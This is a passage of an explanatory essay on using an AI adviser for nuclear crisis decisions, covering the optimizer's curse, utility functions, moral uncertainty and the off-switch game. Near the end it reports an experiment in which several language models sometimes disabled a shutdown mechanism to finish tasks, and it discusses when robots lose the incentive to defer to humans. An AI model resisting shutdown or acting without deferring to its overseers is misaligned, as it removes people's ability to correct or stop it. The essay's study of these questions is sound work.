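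Nobody can establish that the model is better, because the situations are what Peters himself calls "largely unprecedented contingencies". Researchers could test it on conventional crises or against human players in wargames, and a model that failed these tests should not be trusted. Success would be weaker evidence, because a leader facing nuclear war may not behave like a leader in a border clash or an officer in a game. The model could report a range of probabilities, such as 2 to 30 per cent, and whether the ranking stays the same across it. If the ranking changes, choosing an option requires a rule for decisions under unknown probabilities.

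### The optimizer's curse

Even if the adviser's estimates are right on average, with some too high and some too low, an option is more likely to rank first if its value has been overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision-maker who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

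In their simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all truly worth zero. The estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, which is roughly the size of a typical error. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate expects to gain 0.85 on average but gains nothing.

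The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction raises the figure at a separation of 1 from 0.22 to 0.54, because a simulation error had made the original figures too low.

The curse is worse when one option is much harder to assess than another. Say that strike is truly worth −40 and hold −10, with peace at 0. The adviser's errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 40 for strike, which depends on a chain of guesses about the enemy, and 5 for hold. The difference between the two estimates then has a mean of −30 and a standard deviation of

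√(40² + 5²) ≈ 40.3

Strike therefore looks better than hold about 23 per cent of the time, although it is much worse. In those cases its estimated value averages about +13, so the adviser would present nuclear war as better than peace.

More options can make this worse. If planners enter ten versions of strike, each truly worth −40 with an independent error, at least one will look better than hold about 92 per cent of the time. In practice the figure would be lower, because the versions would share assumptions about the enemy and their errors would overlap. Still, giving a president nine more target lists can raise the chance that a strike wrongly looks best, while adding a diplomatic offer would not.

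Hold can also be the harder option to assess, for example if nobody knows what the enemy will do next. If the two standard deviations are swapped, strike still ranks above hold 23 per cent of the time. The error is then usually that the estimate for hold is too low, rather than that the estimate for strike is too high, as before.

### Shrinking the estimates

The standard remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and pull it towards a prior, which here means what one would have expected the option to be worth before the analysis. The less reliable the estimate, the harder the pull:

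Adjusted value = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × prior

*w* = (prior SD)² / ((prior SD)² + (error SD)²)

Suppose the prior for both options is −25, with a standard deviation of 20, and that the estimate for strike gets a weight of 0.2 while the estimate for hold gets 0.94. If the adviser estimates strike at +13 and hold at −10, weighting these estimates against the prior changes them to about −17 and −11, so hold ranks first again. With this correction, strike would wrongly rank first about 3 per cent of the time, down from 23 per cent.

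The ranking changes only because the two estimates get different weights. If both had the same prior and the same error, shrinkage would lower the adviser's expectations without changing its advice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, finds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective, such as estimating the winning option's value accurately or keeping regret low.

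Shrinkage also needs a good prior. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) describe a version for Meta, the owner of Facebook, which can set the prior using data from its many product experiments. In simulations and evaluations at the company, their method reduced the bias more than existing methods. There is no comparable body of data on nuclear crises. In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd and colleagues warn that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so when people have selected the winners.

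In the example, a designer who believed in quick victories might set the prior for strike at 0. The adjusted value would then be about +3, and strike would rank first. Strike would also rank first if the designer kept the prior at −25 but was overconfident and put the error in the strike estimate at 10 when it is really 40. The weight would rise to 0.8 and the adjusted value to about +5. Shrinkage protects against random errors in the analysis, but not against a designer's mistakes about the prior or the size of the error.

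### The value of waiting

Waiting can bring better evidence. Return to the crisis alarm that is real with a probability of 91 per cent, with F = 100 and M = 20, and suppose that a second, independent sensor of the same quality will report in three minutes. The expected costs are:

Launch now: 0.09 × 100 ≈ 9

Never launch: 0.91 × 20 ≈ 18

Wait, then launch only if the second sensor agrees: ≈ 0.2

The last figure is so low because waiting goes wrong only if the second sensor misses a real attack or repeats a false alarm. An adviser that compared only launching now with never launching would recommend launching, even though waiting is about 45 times better.

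The calculation assumes that waiting three minutes does no harm. If the attack is real, missiles may be lost in that time, or the president may lose contact with the crews. In this example, waiting remains best until the loss from delay reaches about 10, which is half of what launching could save. Above that, the adviser should recommend launching on the first alarm, even though better evidence is on its way.

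*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models a similar choice one step earlier, in which an intelligence analyst must either alert a leader or wait for more information. The right time to warn depends on how much harm a false or missed warning would do and how long a response takes to prepare. Even an accurate warning is of little use if it comes too late for the leader to respond effectively.

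The 1979 alarm shows how little time there can be to discover that a warning is false. According to Robert Gates, a later defence secretary quoted by the National Security Archive, a call at three in the morning woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with news of 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he decided to wait for confirmation before calling him. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States must hit back, and was one minute from calling Carter, when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected no launches.

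Waiting is usually worth more when no missiles are in the air. Take the shared example from the previous section with the chance of enemy attack at 0.5, where strike costs 40 and hold costs 50. Suppose that a week of intelligence work would reveal for certain whether the enemy means to attack, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of the attack coming during that week. The expected cost of waiting is

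(0.1 × 100) + (0.4 × 40) + (0.5 × 0) = 26

Real intelligence is never that good, and the enemy might use the week to make its own forces harder to destroy, which would make the outcome of a later strike worse. But waiting is still better than striking at once unless the chance of an attack in the first week is more than one in three. Von Neumann asked why a strike planned for five o'clock shouldn't happen at one. If something useful might be learned in those four hours, that is a reason to wait.

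Some forces let a state act without committing itself. Wainstein and colleagues explain that bombers on the ground needed quick warning to survive, since they could escape only by taking off. But Strategic Air Command (SAC) could launch them on an uncertain warning and recall them later, so acting early preserved options that delay would have destroyed.

Like dispersal, this move may alarm the enemy. During the false alarms of June 1980, SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers watching an American alert might respond with one of their own and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official gave no assurance that they wouldn't, and said he hoped the Soviets had the same safeguards.

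## How does the choice of utility function change the ranking?

Two advisers can agree on every probability and still disagree about starting a war if they count different losses. The table keeps the chance of enemy attack at 0.1, as in the shared example, and changes only which losses the adviser counts. All the numbers are invented.

| What the adviser counts | Cost of strike | Cost of being attacked | Expected cost of hold | Break-even probability | Ranks first |
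|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own nuclear forces | 5 | 100 | 10 | 0.05 | Strike |
| Own population | 40 | 100 | 10 | 0.40 | Hold |
| Everyone | 240 | 300 | 30 | 0.80 | Hold |

Each row has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a row. In the top row, a state that strikes first loses few of its weapons to enemy fire, while one that waits could lose them all. The middle row is the shared example. The bottom row adds 200 for deaths in the enemy country and everywhere else, whichever side starts the war.

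Two utility functions lead to different advice only when the probability of attack lies between their break-even probabilities. At 0.1, an adviser that counts only its own country's population recommends holding, as does one that counts everyone, although the first leaves out most of the people who would die. At 0.6 the two give different advice, and at 0.9 all three functions rank striking highest.

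### Whose deaths count

Counting foreign deaths favours hold because it adds a similar amount to both kinds of war and nothing to peace. A designer could also count them in part. If *w* is the weight of a foreign death compared with a death at home, the break-even probability is

(40 + 200*w*) / (100 + 200*w*)

which is 0.5 when *w* is 0.1 and 0.7 when *w* is 0.5. If striking first killed many more foreigners than an enemy-started war would, say 300 on this scale instead of 200, full counting would put the cost of strike at 340. That is more than the cost of being attacked, so no chance of attack would be high enough to rank strike first.

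The weight can also be negative. In *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Los Alamos National Laboratory), Canavan (1997) adds the damage to one's own side to L times the damage one fails to do to the enemy, so enemy losses improve the score. The reason is deterrence, since a state wants to keep the ability to hurt its enemy so that the enemy won't attack. But the function rewards damage done during a war, when deterrence has already failed.

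Declared American policy excludes some of these choices. In 2013, Obama administration officials said that all US nuclear war plans applied the principles of distinction and proportionality (Lewis and Sagan, 2016, *The Nuclear Necessity Principle*). Distinction forbids attacks aimed at civilians, and proportionality forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain. A utility function that counted only American missiles would contradict this policy because it would give no weight to enemy civilians. Lewis and Sagan argue that the plans would need major changes to meet these principles.

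Supporters of counterforce, the targeting of an enemy's military forces instead of its cities, appeal to the same law. A contributor to *Proceedings November 2023* (2024) objects that deliberately targeting civilians breaches both principles. The United States does target enemy nuclear forces and their command, as Acton (2023) discusses in *Two Myths about Counterforce*. But a list of targets doesn't settle which losses to count. A warhead aimed at a missile silo also kills people who live downwind, and an adviser that left out those deaths would understate the strike's harm.

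### Victory and relative losses

In 1956 the American strategist Paul Nitze defined winning a nuclear war by comparing the two sides' positions afterwards, as Arms Control Wonk's *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?* recounts. Suppose an adviser scores outcomes this way, by subtracting its own side's losses from the enemy's. If the state strikes first, it loses 40 and the enemy loses 90, for a score of +50. If the enemy attacks first, the state loses 100 and the enemy loses 60, for a score of −40. Peace scores 0. Striking now ranks highest even if there is no chance of an enemy attack, because a war that ruins both countries scores better than peace.

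Adding a bonus for victory to absolute losses is less extreme. In the shared example, strike overtakes hold once the expected bonus exceeds 30, which would happen with an 80 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 40. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the prize that would justify a first strike. If the strike succeeds with probability π and a failed strike costs D, the prize must be worth more than

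(1 − π)D / π

leaving aside a fixed cost of acting. With an 80 per cent chance of success, the prize must exceed 25 when D is 100 and 250 when D is 1,000. A higher cost of war therefore makes a first strike harder to justify. But D applies only when the strike fails, so the enemy's dead cost nothing when it succeeds.

In 1980 the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne argued that the United States should plan to defeat the Soviet Union while keeping its own losses low enough to recover, which they took to mean no more than 100 million American deaths. If a designer made this a pass-or-fail test, a victory with 90 million American deaths would score as highly as one with a million.

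A prompt can set a similar aim without a table of scores. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested language models as advisers to a country competing with a rival for a fictional resource called oranium. The stated aim was to control more oranium than the rival, and a nuclear launch would eliminate the rival and win immediately. An adviser that pursued only this aim would recommend a launch, but a language model may also apply values that the prompt leaves out.

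### Time, climate and attitude to risk

A utility function that covers only the first week leaves out later hunger, disease and economic ruin. If these add 60 to the loss from either kind of war in the shared example, the break-even probability rises from 0.4 to about 0.63. Including later effects can also lower the expected utility of hold, as in the preventive wars that Fearon describes. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine that one country is first to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. That country might have an incentive to attack before its rivals catch up, although their nuclear weapons could still deter it.

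Goldstein and Salib also mention that enough detonations may trigger nuclear winter. If nuclear winter added 700 to the "everyone" function whichever side struck first, the break-even probability would be 0.94.

Including future generations in the utility function can favour either option. Suppose that a collapse of civilisation would add a loss of 10,000 for them, and that any nuclear war has a 50 per cent chance of causing one. Strike then ranks first only if the chance of attack is above about 0.99. But if planners believe that a quick first strike would cut the chance of collapse to 1 per cent, strike has an expected loss of 340 and hold has one of 530, so strike ranks first even though the chance of attack is still 0.1. An adviser that cares about everyone who will ever live can therefore still recommend a first strike if it relies on an optimistic estimate of how the strike would go.

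Caution about very large losses can also favour strike. In the shared example, strike loses 40 for certain, while hold loses either nothing or 100. A designer who especially fears the worst outcome might cube every loss. The break-even probability then falls from 0.40 to 0.064, and strike ranks first. But this assumes that the result of a strike is certain. If strike has a 70 per cent chance of costing 10 and a 30 per cent chance of costing 110, its average loss is still 40, but the break-even probability with cubed losses is back at 0.40.

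Canavan's function curves the other way, so each extra warhead counts for less than the one before. A curve of that shape, 1 − e^(−loss/100), would raise the break-even probability in the original example to about 0.52. Canavan chose the shape for its simplicity and said a more detailed one would require facts about preferences that are "not known or knowable".

### What the adviser charges to hold

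*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats waiting as survival when the enemy's threat to retaliate is credible, so the hold option loses almost no utility. Kent and colleagues instead included the risk that a state that waits will suffer a first strike. A designer might also subtract utility from the hold option for lost credibility, assuming enemies and allies will take a state less seriously after it backs down.

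This penalty is an example of Ellsberg's N, the loss that comes with peace. In the shared example, hold then has an expected loss of 10 + 0.9N, so strike ranks first once N is more than about 33. To get that ranking, the designer would have to believe that backing down does about a third as much harm as suffering a nuclear attack. Under the function that counts everyone, N would have to be more than 233 for strike to rank first.

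If lost credibility matters because it makes an attack more likely, it belongs in the probability of attack, and including it in N as well would count it twice. A state also can't lose much credibility by failing to carry out a threat that nobody believed. Goldstein and Salib argue, for example, that the United States could not credibly threaten Russia with a nuclear strike over Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to risk a Russian counterstrike.

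Hold may also need a credit for keeping negotiations possible. If holding gives an even chance of a settlement worth 10, its expected cost falls from 10 to 5.5, and the break-even probability rises to 0.43. An adviser that includes the credibility charge but leaves out this credit is biased towards strike.

### Values left out of the function

No designer can list everything that people care about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this difficulty with that of drafting contracts, where people also struggle to turn their goals into workable terms. A designer therefore uses a proxy, a simpler measure that usually correlates with what people want. For example, the survival of a state's missiles correlates with safety in peacetime, since exposed forces invite attack. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that such a correlation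 doesn't establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the real goal. An adviser that maximised missile survival could protect the missiles by starting a war.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission is certain to do serious harm. In their model, people value several features of the world, and a robot improves the world step by step according to a function that includes only some of them. The result depends on these conditions:

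- People prefer more of every feature, and the robot's function gives a higher score for more of every feature it includes.
- Resources are limited, so having more of one feature eventually means having less of another.
- For any level of utility, the possible states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
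- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough to do great harm.
- The robot continues until its score reaches the highest possible value, or rises without limit.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every omitted feature ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce that feature a little more and use the freed resources to raise its score. Their second theorem is that people's utility ends up below any given level if an omitted feature can fall far enough. This happens whichever features the designer includes, as long as some are missing.

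Suppose a government has a budget of 100 for missile silos and bomb shelters, and the value of each is the square root of the money spent on it. It starts with 10 on silos and 90 on shelters, for a total value of 12.6. An adviser that counts only the value of the silos moves money from shelters to silos. The total rises to 14.1 when the split is even, then falls to 10, less than at the start, by the time the shelters get nothing. The last unit of money moved adds only 0.05 to the value of the silos and takes 1 from the value of the shelters. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which a system gives up a great deal of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in its score.

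The harm stops at 10 because spending can't fall below zero. Human losses in a nuclear war could go much further.

### Does the theorem fit a short menu?

When an adviser chooses once between strike and hold, rather than pushing the world step by step towards a limit, leaving something out of its utility function matters only if it changes which option ranks first. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes cases where optimising a proxy ruins the goal from cases where the proxy stays informative. The function that counts only the state's own population is a harmless proxy at a 0.1 chance of attack, since it gives the same advice as counting everyone.

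A newer result also suggests that short menus are easier. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information about people's values an objective must contain before a very capable AI can safely pursue it. One factor is 1 divided by the highest probability with which the AI could bring about any single outcome. They suggest this factor could be in the millions or billions for an AI that writes software, because there are countless possible futures. In the shared example, hold leads to peace nine times in ten, so the factor is at most about 1.1.

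Marklund and colleagues' finding that random behaviour is safe also doesn't carry over to advice on nuclear war. It holds under their conditions because an AI needs great skill to cause a catastrophe. An adviser that chose at random between strike and hold would recommend nuclear war half the time.

If software drafts the president's four options, it could first search through millions of ways to assign warheads to targets. That search is much closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model than a choice among four options is. A program that counted only destroyed silos might choose larger warheads that slightly improve the odds of destroying them but kill many more people nearby. All four options would then have been selected without counting those deaths.

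Reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, raised broader doubts about *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) in their published reviews. One thought that the paper's conclusions depended heavily on its assumption that people always want more of every feature. Another objected that engineers build AI for specific tasks and test each objective before relying on it. An AI nuclear adviser would have a specific task, but its designers could not test its objective on real nuclear wars.

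Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves the omitted features unchanged. That would favour hold here, since strike changes nearly everything, but a NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that such a rule could also make an AI interfere with changes that would happen anyway. In the second, a human keeps correcting the utility function as the results come in. This works only if the robot acts slowly enough for people to react, and a correction made after a missile launch would come too late.

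### The case for writing the values down

Human strategists leave things out too, and their omissions are harder to find. Arms Control Wonk reports that in the 1950s, advocates of winning a nuclear war rarely stated that aim in public, and implied striking first more often than they openly proposed it.

Canavan's written function is easier to criticise because anyone can see that it rewards enemy losses, that it gives no value to missiles left over after the war, and that L is a choice. Canavan writes that harm to one side and harm to the other are "incommensurate", and that combining them is formally not a sound basis for either side's decisions. When he varied L with 1,000 three-warhead missiles on each side, the cost of striking first stayed at about 0.6 of the cost of striking second. People who disagreed about L could therefore have agreed about the advantage of striking first in that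 case. L mattered more with fewer missiles or with one warhead per missile.

Writing the values down has drawbacks. A figure such as *w* = 0.1 may look like a finding when it is only somebody's opinion. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that a single number could represent human preferences over broad tasks. And if the function is secret, only the few people with clearance can check its assumptions. But they could do so before a crisis, which they can't do with a general's unstated idea of victory.

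### Who should set it?

Ramirez writes in *The Petrov guardrail* that decisions about objective functions are governance questions "disguised as engineering decisions". He is an ophthalmologist writing an opinion piece, but the examples above support him on this point. Moving *w* from 0 to 1 doubles the break-even probability, and no engineering test can show which value is right.

An elected president has the strongest claim to choose on a country's behalf. Lewis and Sagan want the president to commit publicly to a principle of necessity that would restrict nuclear use, which is one way to set values in advance. But a president who adjusted the utility function during a crisis could make it support a decision already made. Settling the function in peacetime would be safer. The legislature could then examine it, and military planners would supply estimates of damage but not the weights.

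This would still leave out most of the people at risk. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield define an AI as misaligned when it acts on a function that differs from the true welfare of the "relevant humans", and in a nuclear war those include allies, neutral countries, the enemy's civilians and people not yet born. None of them votes in the country that owns the weapons. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining different people's preferences to future work. The law of war gives foreign civilians some protection, but it doesn't provide a value for *w*. If nobody chooses one, the function will leave out foreign deaths, which gives them a weight of zero.

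## What if the machine is unsure what its users value?

Designers who can't agree on a weight for foreign deaths could give the adviser several utility functions, each with a credence, or degree of belief, that it represents what the users value. The adviser could then average over the functions and still produce a single ranking. Or it could leave the choice to a human, who may know better what she wants.

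### Averaging over utility functions

Take two functions from the previous section, one counting only the state's nuclear forces and one counting everyone, and keep the chance of enemy attack at 0.1. Strike is then better by 5 under the forces-only function (5 against 10), and hold is better by 210 under the everyone function (30 against 240). Suppose the adviser's credence is 97 per cent in the forces-only function and 3 per cent in the everyone function:

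Advantage of strike: 0.97 × 5 = 4.85

Advantage of hold: 0.03 × 210 = 6.3

Hold ranks first, although the function that favours strike is almost certainly the right one. A credence of 2.4 per cent in the everyone function would have been enough to put hold first. But strike would rank first if the chance of attack rose only from 10 to 12 per cent.

A little doubt prevents a war here, but the same arithmetic can start one. Imagine a planner who sees an enemy attack as the permanent end of the nation. He rates being attacked at 10,000 and striking first at 40, as in the shared example. Under this national-ruin function, hold has an expected cost of 1,000, so strike is better by 960. Now give it a credence of 5 per cent, and give 95 per cent to the function that counts the state's own population, under which hold is better by 30:

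Advantage of strike: 0.05 × 960 = 48

Advantage of hold: 0.95 × 30 = 28.5

The adviser now recommends nuclear war because of a function that is 95 per cent likely to be wrong. If the planner had written a million instead of 10,000, a credence of about 0.03 per cent in that function would have been enough to produce the same recommendation.

Philosophers call this problem fanaticism and study it as part of moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is right or valuable rather than about the facts. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes "maximising expected choiceworthiness" as the most influential proposal for handling such uncertainty. This method takes an option's choiceworthiness, or how good it is according to each moral theory, multiplies it by the credence in that theory, and adds up the results, as the adviser did above. The paper criticises this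 method and proposes non-fanatical alternatives that treat combining theories as a social welfare problem, like combining the interests of a society's members.

Others have recommended averaging for machines. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) reports two reasons to take moral uncertainty seriously when designing them. Moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and when many theories compete, a machine built on just one is unlikely to use the right one.

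Large stakes should affect the advice. A 3 per cent chance that foreign lives matter as much as lives at home is a good reason for caution, and a method that ignored it would have recommended war in the first example. But a designer can change the advice just by writing a bigger number. A cap on losses would help. If no loss could exceed 1,000, the national-ruin function would favour strike by only 60, and the adviser would recommend holding in both examples. But someone has to choose the cap, and that choice can also decide the advice. With a cap of 100, the everyone function would favour hold by only 90, and strike would rank first in the first example.

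### Finding a common scale

Both examples assumed that a loss of 1 means the same thing in every function. Rescaling a function doesn't change how it ranks the options, but it changes the average. If the forces-only losses were ten times larger, the advantage of strike in the first example would be 48.5 instead of 4.85, and the adviser would recommend war.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, make the same point about a theory measured in "utils" and another measured in "micro-utils". The theory with the smaller unit has bigger numbers and so gets too much weight. They consider a common scale critical, but see no clear way to find one for theories as different as utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. Such theories may be impossible to compare. They suggest averaging only theories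 that share a scale, and using another method to combine the results with the rest.

The adviser's own-population and everyone functions do share a scale, because both count deaths and give a death at home the same weight. The forces-only function counts weapons, so averaging it with the others requires an exchange rate between missiles and lives, which was implicit in the first example.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose a general solution. They would rescale every function to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out its values are. They argue that this comes closest to giving each theory an equal say. With only two options, it makes the gap between strike and hold the same size in every function, so that only the credences matter. The adviser would then recommend strike in the first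 example, by 97 to 3, and hold in the second, by 95 to 5, reversing both earlier recommendations. Rescaling therefore keeps the national-ruin function from starting a war, but it also removes the protection that the 3 per cent doubt provided.

Variance also depends on which options are being compared. Suppose the credences are 90 per cent in the forces-only function and 10 per cent in the everyone function, so that strike beats hold by 90 to 10 when they are the only options. Planners then add a third option, giving up the state's nuclear weapons, with a loss of 100 under the forces-only function and 60 under the everyone function. This increases the spread of losses under the forces-only function so much that the gap between strike and hold shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 under the everyone function. Hold now wins by about 0.23 to 0.10 because of an added option that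 both functions rank below hold.

The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, whose author worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, notes that any normalisation that avoids this weakness entirely must either let one theory dictate the result or give up Pareto efficiency, the requirement that no other option be better for some theories and worse for none. The same is true of any normalisation that is immune to lying. If the air force, the navy and the foreign ministry each supplied a utility function, each could gain by misreporting it.

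Gustafsson raises a further difficulty in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*: variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse, in expectation, according to every theory under consideration. In an invented example, an adviser has three equally credible functions and must decide on three alert measures, one after another. Each measure is worth +1 under two of the functions and −3 under the third, with a different function losing each time. If the adviser normalises each decision separately, every measure wins by two to one, but the total is −1 under every function, which is worse than doing nothing.

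Designers might also want the credences to depend on the situation, for example by giving more weight to national survival during a crisis. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a class of methods with shifting credences can reject an option that every value function favours. Suppose the chance of attack is 0.2. The own-population function gives an expected loss of 40 for strike and 20 for hold, while the everyone function gives 240 for strike and 60 for hold, so both favour hold. An adviser that judged strike by the own-population function and hold by the everyone function would compare 40 with 60 and recommend strike.

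### Learning the right function

The adviser could also try to reduce its uncertainty by studying what its users have done. But different values often lead to the same behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that when a person's action is best under both her true goal and a rival goal, a machine that observes it can remain uncertain of her true goal, even if she never makes mistakes.

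If a leader holds fire when the chance of attack is 0.1, her choice is not evidence for either the own-population function or the everyone function over the other, because holding is the best choice under both. The two functions lead to different recommendations only when the chance is between 0.4 and 0.8. Only choices made in the worst crises in history would therefore show which function fits a leader's values, and the adviser would need to know that before such a crisis.

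### The off-switch game

If the machine can't work out what a person values, it can let her decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a machine has an incentive to do this. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The robot in their paper instead tries to get the human what she values, but doesn't know exactly what that is.

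The robot has three choices. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off. Let U be the value of the action to the human, with 0 as the value of the robot being off. If she always chooses correctly, the expected values are:

Act: E[U]

Switch off: 0

Wait: E[max(U, 0)]

Suppose the action has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 50 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −200. Acting is worth (0.9 × 50) − (0.1 × 200) = 25. Waiting is worth 45, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

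Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps for the same reason as waiting for a second sensor, except that the human provides evidence about values. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 50, her decision adds no information. Waiting is then only as good as acting, and it is worse if there is any chance that she will block the action by mistake.

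### Human error and delay

People do make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 50 − 0.1 × *e* × 200 = 45 − 65*e*

This falls below 25, the value of acting, once *e* exceeds about 0.31. Any loss from delay lowers that limit, and the table subtracts 10 for the time the human takes to decide.

| Human error rate | Waiting, no cost of delay | Waiting, delay costs 10 | Acting at once |
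|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 35 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 38.5 | 28.5 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 22 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 19 | 9 | 25 |

With this loss from delay, the robot should stop waiting for the human once the human's error rate reaches about 0.15. A delay that reduced utility by 20 would cancel the benefit of waiting even for a human who never makes mistakes.

The more confident the robot is, the fewer human mistakes it should tolerate. If the chance of the bad outcome is 1 per cent instead of 10, acting is worth 47.5 and waiting is worth 49.5 − 51.5*e*, so the robot should act alone once the human's error rate exceeds 4 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler has poor judgement.

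They also analysed a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action of value U, and let the robot's belief about U be a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ is how quickly the human's willingness to allow the action increases with its value, and a correction is any choice that overrides what the robot would have done by itself. If corrections were random, like a lightning strike that cut the power, the robot would lose |μ| × P(correction) on average by allowing them. The other term is the benefit of corrections that respond to the action's value. Waiting is best when the robot is very uncertain and the human's choices closely track that value.

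Assuming that errors are rarer when more is at stake raises the value of waiting. Suppose she wrongly blocks the good action 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allows the disastrous one less than 2 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 32.5, compared with 27.5 if she made mistakes 27 per cent of the time in both cases. In a nuclear crisis, stress and haste could instead make errors most common when the stakes are highest.

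In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the robot less certain than the evidence justified gave it more reason to defer, but eventually made it less useful. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. An adviser that answered every question by saying that it depends on the user's values would be safe to consult, but it would be little help to a president who had twelve minutes to decide.

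### What Benavoli and colleagues proved

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues thought the original assumptions about belief and human error were unrealistic, so they extended the results to any pattern of either in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that this version models an irrational human as someone who tries to get the worst result, and that its robot never learns what the human prefers.

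They recast the problem as a signalling game, in which one player has information that the other lacks and reveals some of it in a message. The human's message is a set of choices between pairs of options. The robot uses them to estimate her utility function, including how uncertain the estimate is, and finds an option that might improve on what she would otherwise do. It can then carry out the new option, do nothing or defer to her. A human with bounded rationality chooses as if random noise had been added to her utilities, so she is most likely to err when two options are close in value. They proved the following:

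| Robot's knowledge of her utilities | Rational human | Human with bounded rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| Uncertain | Deferring is always best | Depends on the uncertainty and the error |

A rational human picks the better option whatever her utilities turn out to be, so letting her choose is on average at least as good as committing in advance to the option that looks better. If the robot already knows which option is better, an error-prone human can only make the outcome worse by sometimes choosing the other one. The robot must therefore be uncertain to have a reason to defer to such a human, but uncertainty alone isn't enough.

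A robot has less reason to defer to a human when asking her carries a penalty. If it is certain of her utilities, any penalty means it never defers, even when she is perfectly rational. Benavoli and colleagues advise anyone who wants to keep a supervisory role not to penalise the robot for asking. That is reasonable advice for an assistant that handles refunds, their running example, but when missiles may be in the air, the situation imposes the penalty, and no designer can remove it.

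They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that used only its single best estimate of the utilities never deferred, while robots that kept track of their uncertainty, even roughly, sometimes did. This matters for engineers building an adviser, because a program can predict preferences well without measuring how wrong it might be. Forcing people to choose between options they can't compare is also a problem, because it makes a rational person look error-prone to the robot.

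They also find that the human gains nothing by lying to the robot, because it is trying to give her what she wants. They accept that this may not hold with several people and machines. A nuclear adviser would have many users, and the air force might have good reasons to exaggerate.

These theorems concern robots that maximise a human's utility, and existing language models may behave differently. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the work. Most models did so more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over a user's instructions.

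### Carey's objection

A robot calculates the benefit of deferring from its own model of the human and her values. If that model is wrong, the robot may find no benefit in deferring. In the example above, suppose the human errs 5 per cent of the time but the robot's model puts the rate at 40 per cent. The robot then values waiting at 19 and acts, although waiting is worth about 42. Or suppose a programmer left out the possibility that the action is worth −200. The robot is then certain that the action is good and has no reason to ask.

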